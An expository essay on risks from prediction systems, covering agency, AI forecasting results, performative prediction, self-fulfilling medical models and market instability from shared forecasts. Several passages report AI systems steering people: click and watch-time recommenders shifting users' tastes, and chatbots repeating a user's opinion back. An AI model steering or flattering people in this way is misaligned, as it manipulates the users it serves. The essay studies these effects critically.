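# Societal risks from non-agentic prediction systems

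## Prediction, agency and influence

A prediction system is software that outputs estimates of facts or outcomes, in the form of forecasts, scores or rankings, and takes no other action. It affects the world when people and institutions act on its estimates. For example, residents evacuate a valley after a flood warning, or a lender refuses a family a mortgage because of a low credit score. People usually build prediction systems to have this kind of influence, and much of it does good. Societal risks arise when the same influence destabilizes a market, intensifies a rivalry between states or changes what people want, which can happen even though the system pursues no goal.

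A default score estimates the probability that a borrower will fail to repay. A lender fits a statistical model to past loans, and the model outputs a number such as 0.08 for each new applicant. A volatility forecast estimates how widely a price will swing over the next day or month, usually as the standard deviation of returns, and banks use it to decide how much of an asset to hold. A click-ranking model estimates the probability that a user will click on each post a social media feed could show them, and it sorts the posts by that probability.

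The click-ranking model is a less clear example of a non-agentic system than the default score. A loan officer reads the score and can overrule it, whereas the feed shows the top-ranked post without human review.

### Agency as a matter of degree

An agentic system selects its outputs or actions for the outcomes they are likely to bring about. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, define agency in much the same spirit, as the ability to change the world to achieve goals. Real systems have more or less of this. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, therefore decline to give a yes-or-no definition and list four characteristics that raise a system's agency, particularly in combination:

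- **Underspecification:** how far the system can accomplish a goal without a concrete specification of how to do it.
- **Directness of impact:** how far its actions affect the world with no human mediating or intervening.
- **Goal-directedness:** how far it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- **Long-term planning:** how far its decisions depend on one another over time in the service of a goal, or its predictions cover a long horizon.

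Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, reads the papers, follows up the bibliographies and writes the summary. A more agentic system takes only the topic and does these steps itself, so the user no longer specifies which papers matter.

Under a literal reading of the list, even a demographic projection has a little agency. Every trained predictor minimises some measure of error, so it acts as if it had a quantifiable objective, and a forecast for 2040 covers a long horizon. For the risks of prediction, a narrower test matters more, namely whether the objective depends on how the outputs affect the world. The number of minutes that users spend watching videos depends on those effects, while accuracy on a fixed file of past loans does not.

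Directness alone is also a poor guide to agency. Chan and colleagues give the example of factory robots, which run for long periods without an operator but affect only the product in front of them. They call these robots autonomous but say they lack agency. They also hold that the people who build and deploy a system remain responsible for the harm it does, however agentic it becomes.

### Influence, incentives and goals

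Influence is the difference a system's output makes to what people, institutions or markets do, whether or not anyone intended it. If a lender sees a score of 0.08, the score's influence is whatever happens differently than if the lender had seen 0.20 or no score at all. Influence therefore depends on both the system and its surroundings, and a model has none while it is unused.

An incentive to influence is a feature of training or scoring that rewards a system for changing the world it predicts. Suppose that each month a company keeps whichever version of its click model predicted live users' clicks most accurately. A version whose rankings happen to push users into predictable habits will tend to be kept, even though nobody programmed it to do so. Chan and colleagues, citing 2020 work by David Krueger and others, note that even simple predictive algorithms can follow such incentives, depending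 on how their developers train them, and shift users' interests instead of getting better at the task. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz on a more extreme version of this idea, that the only way to be certain where a person will be tomorrow is to make them be there.

A system has a goal if something in its computation compares possible outputs by their consequences and picks the one with the preferred result. A chess program playing itself on a sealed computer has a goal but no influence. A storm-forecasting model that meteorologists fitted once to old weather records can have great influence without having a goal or an incentive.

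Removing a prediction system's goals does not remove its influence. Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI", a non-agentic system that explains observations and gives probabilities, but they recognise that its predictions about an election could still affect the election. Their remedies include asking it for predictions about an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no effect, and using a second copy of the system to withhold answers whose influence would breach ethical guidelines. The first remedy removes a reason for the system to favour a self-fulfilling answer, but real voters still read the forecast. If they react, the forecast will usually be wrong by roughly the amount their reaction changes the result, unless it happens to be a fixed point, a prediction that comes true once published.

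### Private and public predictions

A private prediction reaches only the decision maker who asked for it, while a public one also reaches the people it is about, or so many decision makers that their joint reaction matters. If one fund buys a volatility forecast and sells some shares in response, the forecast affects the price only through that fund's trade. If the same forecast is published, every holder of the shares may sell. Private predictions can still do serious harm, as when a lender refuses an applicant because of a default score the applicant never sees. A forecast that a vendor sells privately to a thousand funds can also have much the same effect as a public one.

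A prediction's influence grows roughly with the product of its authority and its reach. Authority is how far people who see the prediction change course because of it, and reach is how many people, or how much money, it gets to. If either is near zero, the prediction has hardly any effect. Accuracy increases influence mainly by earning trust, which is why a mediocre forecast from a central bank can move more money than an excellent one from an unknown analyst.

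There are reasons to expect AI forecasts to gain on both counts. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post of July 2026, Scott Alexander compares them with superforecasters, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's name for people with unusually accurate forecasting records. A team of superforecasters costs tens of thousands of dollars and takes weeks to answer a question, while an AI forecast cost Alexander $8 and took five minutes. He also expects readers who find a human's "11 per cent" falsely precise to accept it from a machine, and he thinks a branded product is easier to cite than a panel of strangers. This is conjecture about psychology, and his own behaviour is evidence against it. He asked two AI forecasters for the chance of a cryptographically verified treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development, a cause his movement is spending heavily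 on, and disregarded their answers of 1 per cent and 2.2 per cent.

There is less doubt about the reach of prediction systems. Thinking Machines Lab's *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026) describes a single demonstration with 100,000 forecasts. They covered revenue and earnings per share for every company in the S&P 500 share index under 50 scenarios, with each figure forecast once as if the scenario happens and once as if it does not. No team of people could produce that many forecasts for a client in a morning.

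### The forecasting results of 2026

Until recently, cheap AI forecasts were bad, which limited how much they mattered. The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest, run by the forecasting site Metaculus, in which people and AI systems answer about fifty questions on elections, wars and similar events. In July 2026, forecasters on the site gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer round. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that a bot won, for the first time. Two AI systems, one built by the forecasting company Mantic, finished ahead of all the 600 or more human entrants.

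The result of a single fifty-question contest depends a good deal on luck. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a separate Metaculus comparison, run over several seasons, between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. A score of zero would mean that the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals | Professionals significantly ahead? |
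|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer gap has a p-value of 0.935, so two equally skilled teams would differ by at least this much about 94 times in 100. Only the best bots were on par with the professionals. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, and four of the ten professionals still beat every bot on the individual leaderboard.

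A third measure, the benchmark ForecastBench, gives a similar result. In July the research group behind it, the Forecasting Research Institute, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Harford reports that by October the typical superforecaster scored 68.9 on the benchmark's index and the best specialised AI systems 68.8, while ordinary people scored 62.8 and untuned language models a little above 61. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems answer different ones today, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdrew his view of a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, though he now works with one of the AI forecasting companies.

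On the scale Harford explains, someone who answers "50 per cent" to everything scores 50, and an infallible oracle scores 100. Machines have caught up with the best human forecasters, who are far from omniscient. In 2026, the supply of good forecasts changed more than their quality did.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions. He lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges, such as how the chance of a market crash changes if a particular party wins. A minister weighing a policy or a firm weighing an investment mostly needs conditional forecasts, so people are most likely to act on the kind of AI forecast that contests have tested least.

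### Hard cases

The bots in these contests research a question as well as forecast the answer, and choosing what to read next in order to learn something is agentic behaviour. Alexander asked one of them, built by the company FutureSearch, whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes it had started three subagents and read 16 websites, and after five minutes it answered 7% and cited 212 sources. Mantic at first separated research from prediction. Thinking Machines Lab's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes a model that only predicts, using research done by other agents. Mantic's newer system does both in one model, trained as a whole by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The reward is based on the log score, the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened.

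Although the bot resembles a full agent with accuracy as its goal, its training cannot reward it for influencing outcomes. During training, its research tools return only material from before the date of each question, and the answer already exists, so no search or forecast can change it. This follows the idea of consequence-invariant training, in which the effects of deploying a predictor never reward or select it. The bot acts as an agent when it searches its sources, but it only predicts events in the world. That would no longer be true if its tools could write as well as read, for instance by letting it email an official about the decision it was forecasting.

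With recommenders the line runs elsewhere. Crook, in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, considers a neural network that chooses videos on a platform like YouTube, with reinforcement learning on watch time. The simple click-ranking model puts first whichever post has the highest probability of a click now. Crook's recommender favours the video with the highest expected value of

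r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the watch time that follows this recommendation, r₂ the watch time after the next one, and γ a number below 1 that discounts the later terms. Every term after the first depends on what the user will want by then, and the first video can change that. Estimating the sum is the predictor's part. Picking a video because it makes the sum large is the agent's part, and the user's future tastes are among the means available.

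Crook rates the recommender on eight dimensions of agency. It scores high on goal-directedness, low to moderate on autonomy (it acts only when a user prompts it) and very low on embodiment. Crook considers this profile hazardous because people recognise agents largely by their bodies and self-started movement, so they are not wary of a video feed in the way they would be of a stranger selling something.

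*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) shows that prediction and action are harder to separate than they seem, even in a trading program where one part forecasts prices and another places orders. A predictor can be turned into an agent by taking whatever action it predicts a capable agent would take. For example, a model that predicts a grandmaster's moves can play chess. But a model might learn from the records of an expert trader who can tell whether a stock is about to rise or fall, when the records leave out the expert's information. Every trade in those records makes a profit. The model correctly predicts profit after the expert's trades, but it also predicts profit after its own trades, which are guesses and lose half the time. Retraining the model on its own trades corrects the error, but also makes the model more of an agent,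 because its training now depends on the results of its actions.

The part of a trading system that places orders can be more or less agentic, and it can move a market in either case. A fixed rule that buys whenever the forecast rise exceeds 2% affects the market directly without calculating the consequences of its orders. A more agentic program might estimate how its orders will affect the price and space them out to limit that effect.

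Prediction and influence are hardest to separate in a chatbot. Asked for the chance of a recession, it may reply "30%". Its developers first trained the underlying language model to predict the next word of human writing, so it predicts text rather than recessions. They then train it further on its own replies, using people's ratings as the reward, and Douglas and colleagues treat this as the same kind of retraining that corrects the simulated trader. To the extent that the ratings shaped the answer, the system selected "30%" for its effect on a reader. Alexander complains that chatbots at their worst work out a user's opinion from the chat history and repeat it back. A user can't tell from the number alone whether it came from the text prediction or the ratings. To find out, they would need a scored record of the chatbot's past probabilities, which the forecasting bots have but a casual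 conversation doesn't provide.

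## Predictions that change what they predict

Performativity is the causal effect of a prediction on the thing it predicts. Economists worried about this effect long before machine learning. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that economic theory and statistics alone could never forecast the economy, because any forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the outcome (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*).

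The sociologist Robert K. Merton described a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to act in a way that makes it true. His paper *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) illustrates this with a parable about the Last National Bank, which is sound in 1932 until a false rumour of insolvency sends depositors to withdraw their money. The queue attracts more depositors, and within two days the bank is insolvent. Events then seem to vindicate whoever made the prediction. Merton contrasts this with Halley's comet, whose orbit is unaffected by astronomers' predictions.

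Merton was mainly concerned with race. White trade unionists of his time kept Black workers out of their unions because, they said, Black workers broke strikes. Shut out of the unions and of many jobs, some Black workers had little choice but to take work during a strike. Merton argued that the exclusion came first, because Black strikebreaking virtually disappeared in industries where unions had admitted Black workers. A statistical model fitted to the strike records of an industry that excluded Black workers could have been accurate without revealing that the exclusion led to the strikebreaking.

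Merton discussed the opposite case, a "suicidal prophecy" that leads people to prevent what it predicts, only in a footnote. Other writers later rediscovered or renamed the self-fulfilling prophecy. The handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) lists Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect" and Barry Barnes's "bootstrapped induction" among its other names.

### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

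Morgenstern's conclusion was too strong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, showed that a forecaster can in principle account for a forecast's effect before publishing it. Suppose a candidate would win 52% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and that a bandwagon effect adds 0.2 percentage points for every point by which the published forecast exceeds 50%. Publishing a forecast of 52% would then produce a result of 52.4%, but a published forecast of 52.5% would be accurate.

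The general result uses a response function R, which gives the outcome y that follows from each possible published prediction ŷ. Both y and ŷ are on a scale from 0 to 1, and y = R(ŷ). A prediction comes true when R(ŷ) = ŷ, which makes it a fixed point of R. The theorem is that if R is continuous, so that a tiny change in the prediction never makes the outcome jump, at least one fixed point exists.

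In one dimension, the proof uses the gap between the outcome and the forecast, g(ŷ) = R(ŷ) − ŷ. Outcomes lie between 0 and 1, so g(0) = R(0) is at least zero and g(1) = R(1) − 1 is at most zero. Since R is continuous, g is too, and by the intermediate value theorem g equals zero for some forecast from 0 to 1. At that forecast, the outcome equals the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present the same argument as a drawing, in which a pencil cannot move from the left edge of a square to the right edge without touching the diagonal. For forecasts of several quantities at once, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem replaces the intermediate value theorem.

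But to find the fixed point, the forecaster has to know R, which means knowing how people would react to forecasts that nobody has ever published. There may also be several fixed points, and some may have terrible outcomes.

### Three true forecasts of a bank run

Suppose a regulator publishes the probability that depositors will run on a certain bank this month. If the published figure is 20% or less, depositors stay calm and the true chance of a run is 5%. Above that they grow nervous, and the true chance rises in a straight line until it reaches 90% at a published figure of 60%, where it stays. Between 20% and 60% the response function is

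R(ŷ) = 0.05 + 2.125(ŷ − 0.20)

because the chance rises by 85 points while the forecast rises by 40.

A probability forecast comes true, in the sense used here, when it equals the event's actual probability after people have read the forecast. Forecasts of 5% and 90% both meet this condition. Setting R(ŷ) equal to ŷ in the formula gives a third solution, 1/3.

All three forecasts are perfectly calibrated. If the regulator faced many such banks and always published 90%, runs would follow nine times in ten, so its forecasts would match the outcomes, but a great many banks would fail. The regulator therefore can't choose a forecast by calibration alone. Almost anyone would choose 5%, because bank runs are bad. An automated predictor might output any of the three, depending on how its developers train and score it.

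The middle forecast is also unstable. Suppose the regulator starts at 34% and keeps revising the forecast to match the true chance. The published figures rise from 34% to 34.8%, 36.3%, 39.7%, 46.9%, 62.2% and finally 90%. If the regulator starts at 32% instead, they fall to 30.5%, 27.3%, 20.5%, 6.1% and finally 5%. A two-point difference in the first forecast determines whether the bank is likely to survive, even though the regulator follows the same honest procedure both times.

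Traffic forecasts, by contrast, tend to be self-defeating. When a navigation service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to it and fill it up. Suppose the delay on a bypass, in minutes, is 30 minus half the published forecast. A forecast of no delay produces a delay of 30 minutes, and a forecast of 30 minutes produces one of 15. Only a forecast of 20 minutes comes true. Whenever the outcome falls continuously as the forecast rises, there is exactly one such fixed point, so the service does not face the regulator's choice.

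If people's response to a forecast changes abruptly, there may be no fixed point. Suppose every driver avoids the bypass when the forecast is 20 minutes or more and takes it otherwise. A high forecast then empties the road and a low one jams it, so any forecast the service publishes will be wrong.

### From single forecasts to trained models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought this reasoning into machine learning. In one of its examples, a bank that estimates a high risk of default charges the applicant a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Standard training methods assume that the borrowers in the data come from a fixed population, whatever the model predicts about them, while the paper lets the population depend on the model.

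The model's parameters, θ, are the numbers that training adjusts, such as the weight that a score predicting default puts on income. The distribution map D gives, for each θ, the distribution of people's features and outcomes after the lender starts using that model. Both can shift. For example, applicants may close a few credit lines to improve their scores, and the interest rates based on those scores may change who defaults.

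The sensitivity ε measures how strongly the population reacts. If two models' parameters are a distance d apart, the distributions they bring about differ by at most ε × d. Perdomo and colleagues measure this difference by the earth mover's distance, which is the least work (amount moved times distance) needed to turn one distribution into the other if each is treated as a pile of soil. When ε is 0, predictions have no effect on the data and the standard assumption holds.

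There are then two ways to call a model the best. Let Risk(θ, D) be the average penalty for error that model θ incurs on data from distribution D. A model θ_PS is performatively stable if

θ_PS minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_PS)) over all θ

and a model θ_PO is performatively optimal if

θ_PO minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)) over all θ.

A model meets the first condition, stability, if no other model would better fit the data that results from its use. The second, optimality, compares models by how well each would fit the data that its own use would produce. A lender can check stability by training a new model on its existing records and seeing whether it does any better. It cannot check optimality this way, because its records don't show how borrowers would have behaved under models it never used.

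Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, in which people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs. Merton's unionists were in a similar position because the strikes they observed matched their opinion of Black workers.

### What retraining does

When a model's accuracy slips because the data have changed, companies usually retrain it on recent data. Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic (2024), in *Introduction to Performative Prediction*, study this with a model that predicts a single average. Suppose the outcome averages 10 plus half the prediction. A company that starts by predicting 0 sees outcomes averaging 10, so it retrains and predicts 10. Outcomes then average 15, so it predicts 15, then 17.5, then 18.75. The predictions approach 20, where the prediction equals the average outcome because 10 plus half of 20 is 20.

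Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model, from any starting point, whenever

ε < γ/β.

Here β and γ describe the loss, which is the penalty for each error. β limits how much a change in the data can alter the slope of the loss. The loss must also curve upwards by at least γ everywhere as the parameters change, a property called strong convexity. (This γ is unrelated to the one that discounted a recommender's future watch time.) New data can shift the model's best parameters further when β is large or γ is small.

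The proof tracks a change in the parameters through one round of retraining. If the parameters move by a distance d, the data move by at most εd. Given β and γ, the best parameters for the new data then move by at most (β/γ)εd. If εβ/γ is less than 1, each round of retraining shrinks the distance between any two starting models, so by Banach's fixed-point theorem they all converge to a single point. After k rounds, a model's distance from that point is at most (εβ/γ)ᵏ times its original distance.

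In the example, with half the squared error as the loss, β and γ both equal 1 and ε is one half. The distance from 20 therefore halves each round, starting at 20 and falling to 10, 5 and 2.5. After ten rounds it is about 0.02.

The condition can't be loosened in general. Suppose drivers react more strongly than before, so that the delay on the bypass is 40 minutes minus the published forecast. Then ε is 1, which is at the limit. A service that starts from 0 and retrains will publish 40, then 0, then 40 again, and will never reach 20, the forecast that would come true. In the bank-run example, ε is 2.125. Retraining settles there, but it can end at 5% or 90%, depending on where it began. Perdomo and colleagues also construct cases where retraining fails with losses that lack strong convexity or smoothness, even when people react only slightly to the model.

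In the example, the outcome averaged 10 when the prediction was 0 and averages 20 at the end, so part of the improvement in accuracy comes from the outcome moving towards the predictions. The company could easily mistake convergence for the model learning more about the world, because it sees errors shrink with each round until no further retraining is necessary. The increase of 10 is welcome if the outcome is, say, children's test scores, but not if it is burglaries.

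### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate these two sources of accuracy. Let φ be the model in use today and θ a model that might replace it. The risk that θ will have after deployment, its performative risk, splits into two parts:

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term is the new model's error on today's data, and reducing it is learning. The bracket is the change in error from moving the data, and making it negative is steering. The equation is true by simple arithmetic, but it shows that error after deployment can be low either because the model fits people as they were or because it made them easier to predict.

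Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Suppose the coin would land heads 70% of the time if no prediction affected it, and each percentage point by which the published forecast of heads exceeds 50% raises the true chance of heads by a fifth of a point. (A matching coin that favours tails keeps the problem symmetrical.) The loss is the squared error.

| Model | Published chance of heads | True chance after publication | Average loss |
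|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own effect | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Performatively stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Performatively optimal | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

The optimal model overstates the coin's bias by nearly seven percentage points, yet it has the lowest loss. On the data that the stable model brings about, its loss would be 0.194, compared with 0.188 for the stable model. But the optimal model's predictions push the coin further from even odds, which makes it easier to predict and lowers the loss by more than the overstatement raises it. If predictions did not affect the coin, misstating a known probability could not reduce average loss.

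Plain retraining does not select models for this kind of gain, because each round fits the model to data that already exist. It can still move the outcome a long way, as it did from 10 to 20. Choosing among models by their results after deployment does select for such gains, and the company did this when it kept whichever click model did best on live users.

When people react weakly to predictions, stable and optimal models are close together. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two models' parameters differ by at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how fast the loss can change as the data change. When people react strongly, the stable model can be the worst possible one. Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic consider a coin that is fair when the forecast is 50% heads. If each percentage point the forecast moves from 50% shifts the true chance by three quarters of a point in the same direction, retraining leads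 back to a forecast of 50%, which has the highest performative risk of any forecast. A forecast of certain heads would make heads come up 87.5% of the time and would halve the loss. The fair coin is the worst result for predictive accuracy, but someone who cares about the coin staying fair would prefer it. A firm's ability to exploit such differences depends on its performative power, the largest average change it can cause in a population by changing its algorithm.

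### Accurate models that harm patients

In medicine, a prediction can fulfil itself when it leads a doctor to withhold treatment. After deploying a model, many hospitals check its discrimination, which is its ability to give higher scores to patients who go on to have the outcome. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove that a model can keep or improve its AUC after deployment even when using it makes patients worse off.

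Their example is hypothetical but medically realistic. A centre gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, experts advise giving it to fewer people. The centre decides to keep it for the patients likely to live longest, and researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours are the ones that respond to it, so the centre now withholds treatment from the patients it would help and gives it to those who gain nothing.

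Invented survival rates can illustrate the effect on the AUC. Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 70% of these survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of the patients with fast-growing tumours, 50% survive with radiotherapy and 30% without it. When the centre treated everyone, 60% of patients survived and the model's AUC was 0.60. Under the new policy, 50% survive and the AUC is 0.70. The model separates the two groups better because the group it marked as unlikely to survive now has a lower survival rate.

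The formal result covers a simple setting in which the treatment, the outcome and the patient feature in the model each take two values. Before deployment, doctors treat everyone or no one; afterwards, they treat only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome exceeds a threshold. The mix of patients stays the same. If the treatment doesn't make the predicted outcome less likely in either patient group, the AUC cannot fall after deployment. The new policy causes harm when it withdraws treatment from a group that the treatment helps, or gives it to a group that the treatment hurts. The radiotherapy example meets both the AUC condition and the harm condition.

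Only one group's treatment changes in this setting, so if we know the old policy and the purpose of the new one, we can tell whether that group gained or lost by whether the AUC rises or falls.

| Patients the new policy treats | Earlier policy | If the AUC rises, the model's use was | If the AUC falls, it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those likely to do well | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
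| Those likely to do well | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Those at high risk | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Those at high risk | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

A falling AUC is thus good news in half of the cases. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026), a review of 84 works on performative prediction, gives a common example. A hospital predicts which patients will soon be readmitted and gives them extra care after discharge. If the care works, the patients stay at home and the predictions turn out wrong. A manager who judged the model only by its accuracy might switch it off even though it was helping patients.

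Good calibration doesn't show that a model is beneficial either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that if a model is calibrated both on the old data and after deployment, then either it changed nobody's treatment or it changed treatment only where treatment makes no difference. Such a model is useless for deciding whom to treat. In the radiotherapy example, the first model is miscalibrated after deployment, because it predicts 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 30% survive. A retrained model would predict 30%, the centre would keep withholding radiotherapy, and 30% would survive. That model would be performatively stable and perfectly calibrated, with an AUC of 0.70, but the policy based on it would still be harmful.

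The evidence consists of proofs and simulations, with no patient data. In the simulations, harmful cases appeared with treatment effects of ordinary size, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. The problem therefore doesn't require unusual assumptions, but this evidence can't show how many hospitals have it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point to a real practice with the same structure, in which doctors use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. Whether that practice does harm depends on how much those patients would have gained from treatment, which a survival score alone doesn't show. They argue that the best test is a trial that gives the model to a random selection of caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of patients whose caregivers don't have it.

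### Limits of the framework

The distribution map is a strong simplification. In the original version, deploying the same model always produces the same distribution, whatever came before. But a bank's depositors would probably react differently to a 20% forecast in the month after a run than at other times. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) uses a later extension in which the new distribution depends on both the model and the current distribution.

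The map also has no entry for using no model at all. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024), point out that the framework therefore cannot define the effect of deploying a model, only the effect of replacing one model with another. Similarly, the response function in the bank-run example gives the chance of a run for every forecast the regulator might publish, but not for publishing nothing, so the regulator can't use it to find out whether a forecast of 5% calms anyone.

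The retraining theorem does not apply directly to neural networks, because their loss is not generally convex in their parameters. Two networks with very different parameters can also make identical predictions, and people would presumably react to both in the same way. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) therefore treats the data distribution as depending on the model's predictions instead of its parameters.

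In practice, forecasters don't know in advance how their predictions will change outcomes. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, explain why ordinary records may not reveal this. A lender's score is usually a fixed function of the applicant's features, so applicants with the same features always get the same score. If they default often, the lender can't tell how much was due to their circumstances and how much to the interest rate that resulted from the score. The lender can separate the two under certain conditions, for example if it adds some randomness to its scores, but only if it also records the scores it gave. Even Perdomo and colleagues tested their retraining results on a simulator, which started from real credit data but used borrower reactions that they specified themselves.

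*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) objects more broadly that this literature treats performativity as a technical problem to solve. The paper recommends continuous engagement by institutions instead of a search for equilibrium. The bank run example partly supports this view, because mathematics can identify three forecasts that come true but can't determine which to choose. Still, a regulator who hadn't done the mathematics would not know that there was a choice.

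Hardt and Mendler-Dünner name two older ideas that their framework leaves out. One is the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's work on how economic theory changes markets. His best-known case is the Black–Scholes–Merton model for pricing options, which traders adopted and which then helped to bring market prices into line with it. He distinguished between a theory that people merely use, one whose use affects markets, and one whose use makes markets more like the theory, which he called Barnesian performativity. In his account, markets change because people take up a theory and work with it. A distribution map covers only the effects of deploying a predictive model, so it leaves out the effects of a theory that spreads through textbooks and trading habits.

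The other idea is the philosopher Ian Hacking's "looping effect", in which classifying people changes them, and those changes alter the category. Suppose a school system labels some pupils "at risk". The pupils and their teachers may start to behave differently, and after some years the label may mean something different from what officials first meant by it. A distribution map can represent more or fewer pupils falling under the label, but it treats the label's meaning as fixed.

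## How shared predictions can destabilise markets

In a financial market, the people who act on a forecast also set the price it predicts, so it matters how many of them use the same forecast. In correlated prediction, many decision makers rely on the same or similar models, so their errors and actions coincide. This can distort prices because investors' mistakes no longer cancel out. It can also make prices more volatile when the forecasts are right, because many investors respond to them at once.

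### Correlated errors

A share price reflects many people's estimates of what the share is worth. Some estimates are too high and others too low, so their average is usually closer to the truth than a typical estimate. Averaging helps less when people make the same mistakes.

Suppose n forecasters are right on average, each with an error variance (average squared error) of σ², and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of ρ. The error variance of their average forecast is then

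σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

The formula follows from the variance of the summed errors. This variance consists of n individual variances of σ² each, plus a covariance of ρσ² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of forecasters. Averaging divides the sum by n, which divides its variance by n².

| Correlation between errors | Error variance of the average of 100 forecasts | Independent forecasts that would do as well |
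|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01σ² | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.109σ² | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.307σ² | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.604σ² | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.901σ² | 1.1 |

If forecast errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.6, the average of a hundred forecasts is less accurate than the average of two independent ones. Adding forecasters would hardly help, since even the average of a million forecasts would have an error variance of about 0.6σ², where σ² is the error variance of each forecast.

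Suppose 100 funds value a share that is really worth £50, each with a typical error of £5, and the price settles at their average valuation. The price will typically be wrong by 50p if their errors are independent, but by about £3.90 if the correlation between their errors is 0.6.

Suppose the funds' errors are independent, and a vendor then offers all the funds a model that halves their typical error to £2.50 but gives their errors a correlation of 0.6. Any fund manager would want the model. But if all the funds use it, the typical error in the price rises from 50p to about £1.94, even though every fund forecasts more accurately.

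Human analysts don't make independent errors, because they read the same news and talk to one another. If their errors already had a correlation of 0.3, the price was typically wrong by about £2.77 before the vendor arrived, and the new model reduces that error. A shared model can therefore make prices more or less accurate, depending on how much it improves each forecast and how similar the forecasts already were.

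Shared predictions can also destabilise lending. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) describes how many firms could build their models from the same open-source components or data libraries. An unnoticed error in one of these could lead all of them to misjudge the same risk and misprice credit. If every lender underestimates the risk that restaurants will default, too many restaurants open on cheap credit, and all the banks lose money at once instead of just one. The Bank compares this to the years before 2008, when lenders collectively mispriced risk and helped to fuel a debt bubble.

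### Volatility forecasts and forced selling

The economists Jon Danielsson and Hyun Song Shin use the term endogenous risk for risk that market participants create by reacting to events and to each other. In *Endogenous Risk* (2003), they compare it to the swaying of London's Millennium Bridge on its opening day in June 2000. People adjusted their steps to keep their balance, and because the same sway affected everyone, they adjusted in unison, which made the bridge sway more. An engineer who assumed that people walk independently would have estimated a near-zero chance of a thousand of them falling into step.

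Risk limits can have a similar effect in markets. Many banks and funds limit their holdings so that they have only a 1% chance of losing more than their capital over a given period. If returns follow a normal distribution, 1% of them fall more than 2.33 standard deviations below the average. Treating the average return as zero, a fund with capital of 100 can hold a position of at most

100/(2.33σ)

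where σ is now the volatility forecast for the period. A forecast of 5% permits a position of about 858, and a forecast of 10% permits about 429. If the forecast doubles, the fund has to sell half of what it holds.

For one fund this is prudent, and its sales have little effect on the market. Suppose many funds share the forecast and the limit, and volatility rises by half a percentage point for every 100 that each fund sells. News raises volatility from 5% to 6%, so each fund must cut its position from 858 to 715. These sales raise volatility to 6.7%, which lowers the permitted position to 639. Further sales raise volatility to 7.1% and then 7.3%, and it settles at about 7.4%, with each fund holding 581. The news accounts for 1 percentage point of the increase and the funds' own selling for the other 1.4.

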